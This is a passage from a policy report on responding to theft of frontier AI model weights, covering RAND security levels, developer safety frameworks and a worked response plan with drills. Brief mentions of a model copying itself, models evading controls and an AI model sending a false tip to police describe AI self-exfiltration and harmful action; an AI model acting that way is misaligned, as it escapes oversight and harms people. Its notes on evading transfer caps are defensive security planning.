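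This record is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a developer may not notice a theft or may decide not to announce it. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted in April 2025 that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents in the past. OpenAI has since published a long technical report on the Hugging Face breach, but only after the victim disclosed it.

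### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach a model's weights, from simple tricks on employees to a military takeover. They divided attackers into five groups by resources and skill and estimated how likely each group was to succeed with each method. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 percent chance, according to RAND's announcement (2024).

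Each security level is a set of measures meant to stop one of the five groups. SL1 consists of basic measures that work only against amateurs. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable states and includes measures that were not yet feasible in 2024. By picking a level, a company also decides which attackers it does not expect to stop.

RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, hire outsiders to test the defenses, and set up programs to detect disloyal insiders. None of its priority measures was in wide use at the time, though RAND considered all of them feasible within a year. Keeping fewer copies and limiting access would also help after a theft, because staff could quickly check which copies the thief could have reached and investigators would have fewer accounts to examine.

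The researchers offered the levels as guidelines and said companies should not treat them as part of a compliance regime. The levels are now a common reference point, and Anthropic uses them in its safety policy.

### The SL3 framework of August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching the middle level. The researchers adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company can put them in place gradually over six to 12 months. A developer that started on the publication date, 25 August 2026, would finish between late February and late August 2027.

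SL3 is designed to defend against organized cybercrime and insiders. A foreign intelligence service with more money and time could still get past these defenses, so a developer that has implemented all 262 controls still needs a response plan. The government's role is also hardest to predict when a foreign state is the thief.

NIST's catalog includes incident response controls for training, testing, reporting and a written plan. A developer working toward SL3 can start with these. But NIST wrote the catalog for organizations of all kinds, and it does not address decisions specific to AI, such as whether to keep selling a model that an adversary has copied.

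### Measures that give the developer time

A second RAND report deals more directly with detection. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and found several measures that none of the five covered in detail. RAND's SL3 framework may have since filled some of these gaps.

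Two of the measures involve trying to steal the company's own weights. In one, software inside the protected system repeatedly tries to send the weights out. In the other, a team of testers periodically tries to break in and do the same by hand. If an attempt succeeds, the company finds the weakness before a thief does, and if it sets off an alarm, the staff get practice in responding.

These tests are the closest equivalent in AI security to the mock attacks at nuclear plants. To test the whole response, the company would have to extend the exercise beyond its security staff. Someone would have to wake the executive who can take the model offline and check whether the number listed for the FBI works at night.

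Another measure limits how fast data can leave. Software monitors for unauthorized attempts to extract the weights and slows the outgoing traffic, which gives staff time to act. At higher security levels, hardware can enforce the limit.

Suppose a complete set of weights takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabyte per second could copy it in about 33 minutes, probably before the person on call had understood the alarm. If the developer limited the connection to 10 megabytes per second, copying would take almost 56 hours, so the developer could investigate, call for help and cut the connection while the thief still had only part of the file. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a patient thief could divide the transfer among several routes.

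Mitch and colleagues called for pilot programs to test these limits, noting that existing standards did not cover them. A company that installs such a limit still has to decide who may cut the connection, and whether that person should first ask the FBI if it wants to watch the thief.

### RAND's proposals for working with the government

For the same report, Mitch and colleagues studied seven security regulation and certification systems in US industries, including nuclear, chemical and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. Interviewees said that information from the government was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agency contact points caused confusion.

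The researchers proposed that one federal agency be the lead contact for AI developers. NIST's AI center had already been suggested for this role, but they thought CISA or the NSA might be better suited to work involving intelligence. The government had not chosen a single contact by December 2026. A lead agency would save time only if its staff could reach the other agencies at any hour. Otherwise, the developer would have to make an extra call before reaching an investigator.

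Mitch and colleagues also considered two ways to share classified intelligence. The first is to give selected employees security clearances, a process Anthropic has asked the government to speed up. Cleared employees can read detailed information, but only in a specially secured room. The second is to share a "tearline", a declassified passage that gives the main point without revealing the source.

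A tearline might give the developer the address of a server that held the stolen weights without revealing how an intelligence agency found it. The night shift could act on the address immediately. A clearance would be more useful for a longer discussion, such as one about whether shutting down a system would interfere with an operation against the thief.

A developer also needs different information after a theft than before one. An industry expert told the researchers that the government shared too much technical data that companies could often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. The criticism is fair for prevention, since an executive deciding how much to spend on security needs to know whether foreign states are targeting the company. After a theft, the developer urgently needs the technical details, and the government may be the only one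 that has them.

The researchers warned that sharing more information can give a security team more than it can process, causing it to miss what matters. They also pointed out that companies had made little use of many of the government's information-sharing platforms. They therefore recommended that developers first tell the government what information they need.

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies and agencies exchange information on cyber incidents, has already run tabletop exercises with the AI industry, in which participants talk through a hypothetical incident. Even if there is no federal plan to test, a developer could learn from such an exercise which agency expects to lead, and the agencies could learn what they would need to ask.

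The strictest of the researchers' proposals resembles nuclear regulation. Congress would create a regulator for developers of high-risk models, who would have to report unauthorized access to their systems or exfiltration of data within 72 hours of discovering it. Unlike under the laws of California and New York, they would have to report even if nobody had been hurt. The regulator could send inspectors to walk through a company's incident response and compare its plans with its practice. Developers would also report every quarter on how long they took to detect and respond to incidents.

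Such inspections would show whether a company had a working plan, even if the plan was never made public. The researchers acknowledged that this approach would place the heaviest burden on industry, that the government might lack the technical expertise to keep the rules current, and that companies might do only what the checklist required. The proposal also checks the developer's part of the response better than it defines the government's, because the regulator would receive the report but other agencies would still have to pursue the thief.

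### What the developers' frameworks cover

Frontier safety frameworks mostly set conditions that a company should meet before it develops or releases a more dangerous model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these frameworks, found that every policy it studied included a commitment to protect weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves as models became more capable. Such commitments cover how hard the weights should be to steal, but not whom at the company the FBI should contact if an FBI agent finds them on a server abroad.

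**Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" measures to more of the ways people could misuse such models. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because companies with weaker protections could then set the pace of AI development.

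That reasoning makes a response plan more important, because a company that expects thieves its planned security may not stop should know what it will do when one succeeds.

Two of Anthropic's plans could help after a theft, although the company presents them as ways to reduce risk beforehand. It intends to reach an "eyes on everything" state, collecting logs of all critical development work in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders. Investigators could use the same logs to trace who had handled the weights. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to new chemical and biological weapons, and to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early. If a thief took a model that could help develop such weapons, officials would already have some idea of what to look for.

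Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's law, and says it covers both the protection of weights and the response to safety incidents. However, because of California's injury requirement, a developer could write a response section that satisfied the law but did not apply on the day of the theft.

Anthropic (2026) used a better definition of a critical safety incident in a June 2026 policy proposal. It included any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights, and deliberate, malicious changes to them, even if no one was hurt. A company that used this definition in its own procedures would start its response when it discovered the theft.

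**OpenAI.** In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. This condition does not restrict a thief who has the weights, because the thief can use the model without OpenAI releasing it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could not shut down a stolen copy, but the framework's examples concern models that evade controls or act on their own, so a copy that obeyed a thief would fit the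 definition poorly.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Later that month, OpenAI described a rule on severe alerts and a notification plan. These would help OpenAI respond to a theft only if they also applied to human intruders.

Mitch and colleagues reviewed the security standards behind the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They found a variety of sources, including NIST's catalog, RAND's 2024 report, NSA guidance and a standard for auditing service companies. They described the frameworks that some developers had adopted as a patchwork, often without much technical detail. This could slow a response involving several companies. If a thief used the same method against two developers, the developers' staff might first have to work out whether they were describing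 the same weakness.

Industry guidance is more explicit about roles. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes a response plan, playbooks and a "RACI" chart, which shows who is responsible and who is accountable for each task, and whom to consult or inform. The chart serves much the same purpose as the responsibility matrix in the nuclear rule. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the coalition, so they have a common format available for their own plans, though membership does not show that they use it.

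In letters announced on 30 April 2026, members of Congress also asked the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, how the companies guarded against Chinese espionage, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies to notify the US government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The last question suggests that the answer was not easy to find in the companies' public documents.

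Some or all of these companies may have thorough but confidential response plans. A company can have good reasons not to publish details such as the telephone numbers of its security staff.

### Whether to publish a response plan

A company that publishes its plan could help a thief. If the thief knew that staff would investigate any transfer larger than 50 gigabytes, they could send the weights in smaller pieces. If the plan named the person who can shut down the servers, the thief could try to distract or impersonate that person. Even knowing that the company planned to watch an intruder for some time before acting could help, because the thief would have more reason to hurry.

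All these examples depend on operating details, which a company can leave out. It could publish the types of event that start a response, the job titles of the people who make the main decisions, and the deadline for calling the government. It would share the names, alarm thresholds, locations of decoys and technical steps only with a smaller group. A thief already assumes that a developer will react to stolen weights and probably call the FBI, so confirming this reveals little.

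The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes what a contingency plan must contain, while the sensitive details of each site's plan stay protected. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages redacted and aims to have independent outsiders review them. A developer could similarly publish the general outline of its response plan and have a reviewer check that the confidential part exists and makes sense.

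Even general triggers need some care. A developer can safely publish "a credible report that someone outside the company is running the model", but describing the behavior that makes it suspect an employee could teach insiders what to avoid. The case for publishing roles and notification deadlines is stronger, because other organizations need them to help respond. A cloud company that finds the weights on a rented server has to know which department to call, and government officials can plan around a developer's deadline only if they know it.

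AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI to go further and disclose its security track record, along with the threats and attackers it did and did not plan to withstand. The track record would let outsiders judge whether the company's defenses and responses had worked. Listing the attackers that a company does not expect to stop is riskier, because it could encourage them. But companies already reveal something similar when they announce a security level, and the government needs to know which attackers a company does not expect to stop so that it can plan for them.

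Legal risk may discourage publication more than the fear of helping thieves does. California and New York can penalize a large developer for breaking a promise in its published framework, so a vague promise is safer for the company, though less useful to everyone else. A developer worried about this could share its exact deadlines privately with the FBI and CISA, so that at least those agencies could plan around them.

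## A response plan for stolen weights, worked through

A developer can use the five-part form of the 1978 nuclear rule to plan for a theft of model weights. The plan below is original to this report, and no agency has approved it. Its thresholds and deadlines are illustrative, and a real company would need to replace them with figures that suit its own network and staff.

The hypothetical developer has a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Each parameter takes up one byte, so a full copy of the weights is about one terabyte. The developer runs the model on a cluster of servers rented from a cloud company. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm goes off because the cluster is sending an unusual amount of data to an unfamiliar address.

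### How fast the weights can leave

Engineers measure network speed in bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so a complete copy is eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, an unremarkable speed for a data center, the copy takes:

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If the developer caps all outgoing traffic from the cluster at 10 megabits per second, it takes:

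8 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

The cluster could still serve text to customers under a cap this low. At roughly four bytes of English text per token, 10 megabits per second can carry about 300,000 tokens per second, before encryption and other overhead. The cap would be impractical for a cluster that sends out images or video.

Suppose the alarm sounds when 10 gigabytes, or 1 percent of the weights, have gone to addresses the company has not approved. The thief reaches that point in 80 seconds without the cap and in a little over two hours with it. The table shows how much the thief has by the time staff disconnect the cluster.

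| Time from alarm to disconnection | Copied at 1 gigabit per second | Copied at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 GB | 10 GB |
| 5 minutes | 48 GB | 10 GB |
| 30 minutes | 235 GB | 12 GB |
| 2 hours | 910 GB | 19 GB |
| 24 hours | 1,000 GB (complete) | 118 GB |

Without the cap, the engineer on call must be able to disconnect the cluster without asking anyone. Waking an executive and explaining the alarm could easily take half an hour, and by then the thief would have almost a quarter of the weights. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts would allow the same loss. If the engineer waited two hours for the FBI to call back, the thief would have nearly all of them.

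The plan therefore lets any on-call engineer disconnect the cluster at any time without permission, but requires permission to leave it connected. If nobody disconnects it, software does so once 50 gigabytes have left, and only the chief executive can raise that limit. At full speed, staff have a little over five minutes after the alarm before the data reaches the limit. With the cap on transfer speed, they have almost nine hours, which is enough time to ask the FBI whether it wants to watch the thief.

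A mistaken disconnection may interrupt service for a few hours, but nobody can undo a completed copy. To reduce false alarms, staff register large legitimate transfers such as backups in advance, and two people approve each one. The automatic cutoff also helps if automated attacks move faster than human responders, as participants at NIST's May workshop warned they may, according to MeriTalk.

A thief could try to get around these limits in several ways. Ten connections, each capped at 10 megabits per second, could together copy the whole model in about 22 hours, so the cap has to apply to the cluster's total traffic. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter would halve the copying time. A thief could also copy slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold, but this would take more than eight years if the alarm counts all unapproved traffic over 30 days.

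### What the plan covers before the matrix

No government agency has told the developer which attackers to prepare for. The plan assumes the thief could be a foreign state, because staff will not know in the first hours who set off the alarm, and a state is the hardest case. It covers theft by outsiders and employees. It also applies if the model may have copied itself, until staff know the cause.

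**Generic planning base.** The traffic alarm is one initiating event. Others are:

- a monitoring system that fails or shows signs of tampering;
- a missing drive that held weights;
- a tip that somebody outside the company is running the model;
- a call from an official who says the government has found a copy.

The list includes the failed monitor because an intruder may disable the alarm before starting the transfer. The Vanguard USA reports that the October federal practices recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. The list also includes the official's call because, as Wasil and colleagues point out, intelligence agencies could learn of a planned theft from foreign actors' communications. The government might then tell the developer about the theft before the developer's own alarm sounds.

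When the traffic alarm goes off, staff aim to stop the transfer before 50 gigabytes have left and to find out within a day whether a complete copy of the weights has left the company's control. The active response ends when staff have closed the thief's route, tested the repair and warned the likely victims. The search for the stolen copy continues until equally capable models are freely available.

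The **company planning base** lists every copy of the weights, the accounts and keys that can reach each copy, and the people who hold them. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, recommends cataloging such accounts and mapping where data flows. He also recommends a containment decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing.

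The plan calls for disconnecting the whole cluster because the thief may hold keys to more than one server. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes the same problem with compromised AI agents, which can reach so many connected services that isolating one machine may not contain them.

The nuclear rule in the Federal Register required licensees to keep response equipment accessible and in working order, with enough spares to cover failures. For the developer, that equipment is mainly telephones and a messaging service outside the company's network, since the intruder may be reading its email. A printed list of telephone numbers is also useful if staff have to shut down the system that holds the electronic list.

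The rule also called for a discussion of the laws and policies that limit a response, including where a site security force's jurisdiction ends. The developer needs to know which machines it controls and which belong to the cloud company. Its lawyers also need to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is still in force, because it protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that the law would expire in December.

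### The company's part of the matrix

The table uses job titles, but the real plan would give the name of each person and a deputy.

| Task | First hour | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain | On-call engineer disconnects the cluster and cancels the keys used there | Head of security checks every other copy of the weights | Head of security reconnects the cluster after a dummy file triggers the alarm |
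| Preserve evidence | On-call engineer leaves the servers running and copies the logs to separate storage | Head of security asks the cloud company and the receiving host to keep their records | General counsel sets the date on which staff may delete anything |
| Confirm loss | On-call engineer adds up the data sent to the address | Head of model engineering decides whether the thief could have a complete set | Outside investigators check the decision |
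| Notify | Head of security calls the FBI, then CISA | General counsel files any reports that the law or the EU code requires | General counsel sends corrections and updates |
| Warn | Head of model engineering retrieves the list of the model's dangerous abilities | Head of security privately warns the most exposed organizations | Chief executive decides when to tell the public |
| Watch for use | Security staff search other logs for the same address | Head of model engineering chooses questions that help identify the model | Security staff check public AI services for it every week |

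To confirm the loss, staff have to look at more than Sunday morning's transfer. Even if the software cut the connection at 50 gigabytes, the thief may have taken the other 950 gigabytes over the previous months. The plan treats the whole model as stolen if the logs have gaps or unexplained transfers add up to 400 gigabytes, since a compressed copy could be about that size. The October practices, as National Law Review summarizes them, advise having people verify key facts and cross-checking those facts with AI models from a different family. This also makes sense when an intruder may have altered the model.

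The developer should prepare the warning list long before a theft, based on its own tests of the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the list might start with hospitals, power companies and the makers of widely used software. If it can help design pathogens, the list would include companies that make DNA to order. Each warning should tell the recipient what to do, such as which systems to patch first, because a hospital can do little with the news that someone has stolen a powerful model.

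The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes a formal report to a designated government body from the ongoing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The response plan gives these jobs to different people, so the general counsel can spend a day getting the formal report right while the head of security sends another developer the thief's network address.

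The fifth part of the plan, the procedures, turns the table into instructions for each person. The engineer's instructions fit on one card: disconnect the cluster, cancel the keys, leave the servers on, copy the logs, and call the head of security. It also includes an assurance that the engineer will not face discipline for disconnecting the cluster by mistake. Without that, a junior employee might wait for permission despite having the authority to act.

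### What to do if the government does not answer

The next table covers the government's part as of December 2026. It separates what the developer knows from what it assumes, and gives a default action for each task.

| Government task | Known | Assumed | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether to disconnect (first hour) | No published federal plan tells a developer to wait | The FBI may want to watch the transfer | Disconnect at 50 GB or earlier |
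| Take the report (first hour) | The FBI and CISA accept reports of intrusions | Somebody with authority will see the report that day | Call again every hour, try another FBI office, record each attempt and keep working |
| Secure evidence held by others (first day) | The FBI can seek court orders for a host's records | It will act before the host deletes them | Ask the host to keep the records and freeze the storage |
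| Identify the thief (first day) | The FBI leads on this | Intelligence agencies may know more than they can share | Prepare for a capable thief and do not name one publicly |
| Restrict the model (first day) | The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June | A similar letter could arrive without notice | Keep offering the model unless it would help the thief attack customers |
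| Warn likely victims (first day) | CISA warns potential targets of cyberattacks | It will explain what the stolen model can do | Send the company's own warnings after 24 hours at the latest |
| Find and remove copies (first month) | Investigators can seek legal authority to search or seize a server | Agencies may act abroad without telling the company | Search public services and report any copy to its host, but do not enter the system |

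The 24-hour limit on warnings is a compromise. The FBI should have a chance to object, because a warning could reach the thief or disrupt an investigation. But the thief can begin using a complete copy almost immediately, and organizations cannot prepare if they hear nothing for a week. If the developer learns that an attack on a particular hospital is imminent, it calls the hospital and the police at once.

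Lawyers may want to delay even the first call to the FBI. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case against the company. The Super Intelligence Force seems to have recognized this problem. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so AI companies would report them. CNA describes a similar discussion in November but mentions protection for operators of critical infrastructure, not AI developers.

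A developer should not rely on this protection until an agency puts it in writing, and even then it might not protect the developer against a state government. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November. The plan therefore limits the first call to five facts: when the transfer began, which system sent the data, how much left, where it went and whether it has stopped. The company won't know the cause yet, so it loses little by not discussing it. The general counsel has 15 minutes to comment on the wording but cannot block the call.

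### What the developer may not do itself

While examining the logs, an engineer might find a working password for the server that received the weights. Logging in to delete the copy could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which generally prohibits entering a computer without authorization and has no exception for a victim trying to recover stolen data. If the server is abroad, the engineer might also break that country's law.

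The plan prohibits staff from:

- entering the thief's server, even with a password that works;
- planting code in a decoy file that would damage the thief's machines;
- flooding the server with traffic to slow the transfer;
- paying somebody else to do any of these things.

Staff can still cut their own connections, ask a host to enforce its terms of service, and test a public AI service as ordinary customers. If the thief is using a hacked computer, its owner can let the developer help remove the copy. Investigators should preserve the evidence before anyone deletes anything, since the server may show whether the thief sent the weights elsewhere.

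### Misuse by an account holder

Misuse needs a shorter matrix because the developer still controls the model and can cut off the user's access. In this example, the initiating event is an alert that a paying customer has used the model to find weaknesses in a water company's network.

| Task | What the developer does | If the government does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | On-call analyst blocks the dangerous requests within an hour, and head of security decides whether to close the account | Close the account within 24 hours |
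| Preserve evidence | Analyst saves the requests, answers and payment details | Keep them for a period set by the general counsel |
| Confirm | A second analyst checks whether the customer has permission to test the network | Ask the water company through a contact found independently |
| Notify | Head of security calls the FBI, or the police if lives are at risk | Keep calling and record each attempt |
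| Warn | Head of security gives the water company the weaknesses that the model found | Do this the same day without waiting for the FBI |
| Watch | Analyst looks for the same customer behind new accounts | Share the signs with other developers, within limits approved by counsel |

The confirmation step matters more here than in a theft, because companies hire security specialists to look for such weaknesses. The analyst can't rely on a phone number from the customer, who may have invented both the permission and the person who supposedly gave it.

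The FBI may want the account left open so it can identify the customer. The developer can agree for a day if it blocks requests that would advance the attack. The developer should also decide in advance when it may give a customer's messages to the government without a court order. Federal privacy law limits such disclosures by some providers but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten life. It is not entirely clear how these rules apply to conversations with an AI model.

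### Working with classified arrangements

Some of the government's arrangements with developers may already be secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Developers outside those discussions should not assume that the measures cover theft, and those taking part still need a plan that their night staff can follow.

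The developer can start by asking each relevant agency for a named contact, a deputy and a phone number someone answers at night. A company whose models have gone through the NSA's voluntary testing probably knows suitable people already. It should ask them whether they would handle a theft, since the people who arrange model tests may have no part in investigations.

It also needs employees with security clearances. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one cleared person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A smaller company could have two cleared employees take turns on call, but the one on call might be an hour away from a room where they can discuss classified information.

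The company and the agency then agree on triggers. For example, an alarm from a particular cluster could be "Condition 1", and confirmation that a complete copy has left could be "Condition 2". The classified document describes what the government will do under each condition, while the company's plan gives ordinary staff only their own instructions. For Condition 1, the instruction might be to call a specific number before disconnecting the cluster. An engineer can follow it without knowing why the agency wants the call.

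The 50-gigabyte limit still applies during the call. On an uncapped cluster, that leaves about five minutes, which is rarely enough to reach an official and get a decision. An agency that might want to watch a thief should therefore ask the developer to install a cap beforehand. The developer should put the same instruction on every cluster's card, because if only one card had it, staff could infer that the government had a special interest in that cluster.

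A thief could exploit this arrangement by calling the night shift, claiming to be from the NSA and asking staff to leave the connection open. Staff should hang up and call the number in the plan. If the request is real, the head of security asks whether it is a legal order and, if so, under what law. If it is not an order, the company's own limit still applies unless the chief executive raises it.

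### Practicing with and without the government

The developer's first drill should assume that the government does not respond. One night, with few employees told in advance, testers send a one-terabyte file of random data from the cluster to a server the company owns. Colleagues playing the FBI and CISA do not answer calls. The staff pass if they disconnect the cluster before 50 gigabytes leave, account for every copy of the weights by the end of the day, and have usable warnings ready within 24 hours.

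The drill's clock should start when the weights are transferred rather than when the alarm goes off. In a case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A drill that started with the alarm would have tested only the last few days of that delay.

Testers can also leave a working password for the receiving server in the logs. If an employee uses it to delete the file, the company has found a serious problem with its training. In a real theft, the same act could destroy evidence and expose the employee to prosecution.

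The company then repeats the scenario with officials. CISA's first tabletop exercise on AI incidents lasted four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. An uncapped theft of this model would take less time than that, so a similar exercise on stolen weights should focus mostly on what happens after the weights have been copied.

In the second drill, the FBI might ask the company to leave the connection open while the Commerce Department bars the company's foreign employees from working on the model. CISA might ask for technical details that the general counsel wants to withhold. If the agencies decline to take part, former officials can play their roles, but they can only guess at the agencies' current plans.

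Comparing the two drills shows where government involvement helps and where it slows the response. If staff disconnected the cluster in three minutes on their own but took 40 minutes with an agency on the line, the company and the agency need a clearer rule for that decision. The company should move an entry from "assumed" to "known" only when an agency confirms it in writing, because an official's remark during an exercise might not bind the person on duty during a real theft.

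### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear licensee needed an acceptable plan to get or keep its license, but an AI developer needs no federal license to train or run a model. It can keep operating with a poor plan or none. The White House accord creates some pressure, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments.

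No regulator approves the plan either. The NRC could in principle compare a licensee's matrix with the federal plans, but an auditor hired by the developer can check only whether the company's own part makes sense. The nearest substitute is to send the government table to the FBI and the NIST and NSA centers and ask for corrections. They may not reply, but the company will at least have told them what it will do if they stay silent during a theft.

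The lack of an agreed design basis threat is harder to fix. A developer can use RAND's SL3, which describes protection against organized cybercrime and insiders, to decide how much to spend on defense. But RAND is a research organization and cannot commit the government to dealing with stronger attackers. The NRC told the nuclear industry that federal agencies were responsible for threats beyond the design basis threat. AI developers have no comparable published commitment, so the plan cannot leave attackers above a certain level to the authorities.

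The comparison with nuclear material is weakest once the weights have been copied, because seizing one server does not account for any other copies. The matrix therefore has a row for watching for the model's use, where a nuclear plan could have a row for recovering the material.

### Whether such a plan encourages companies to overstep

Planning for the government not to respond could encourage a company to do the government's job. Staff who have practiced acting alone may stop waiting for an answer, or start treating silence as permission. An agency may also be silent for a good reason, such as an operation against the thief that it cannot discuss on an open line, and the company's default action could ruin that operation.

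After Anthropic disclosed the incomplete visa applications, Jay Clayton said the government had told the company to "get in there and assist" the affected organizations and patch their systems, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic could lawfully do that with the owners' consent, but an engineer who took the instruction literally after a theft might enter a victim's network without permission.

OpenAI has taken a more modest position on national security decisions. In a July statement of principles quoted by Broadband Breakfast, it said companies like it should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to retaliate against a foreign state, but it is less useful for deciding whether to unplug a server while the weights are being stolen, because that decision belongs to the company, which has minutes to make it.

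The plan answers the objection by giving the company no extra powers when the government is silent. Each default has to be something the company could lawfully do on an ordinary day, and it can involve only acting on the company's own systems, acting on someone else's with the owner's consent, or telling somebody what the company knows. Some lawful acts could still go too far. For example, publicly accusing a foreign government could start a diplomatic dispute, so the plan lets staff describe the thief's methods but leaves that accusation to officials. Anthropic has named Chinese companies and a state-sponsored group on its own authority, and a developer that thinks this was right would write a different rule.

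Following the plan could still disrupt a secret operation. An agency can reduce this risk by giving the company a contact and agreeing on triggers, and it is better placed to do this than the company is to guess what the agency wants. Without a plan, the risk would remain, because the engineer on duty would still have to decide whether to cut the connection. The engineer would also be more likely to use the thief's password if nobody had explained beforehand why that was forbidden.
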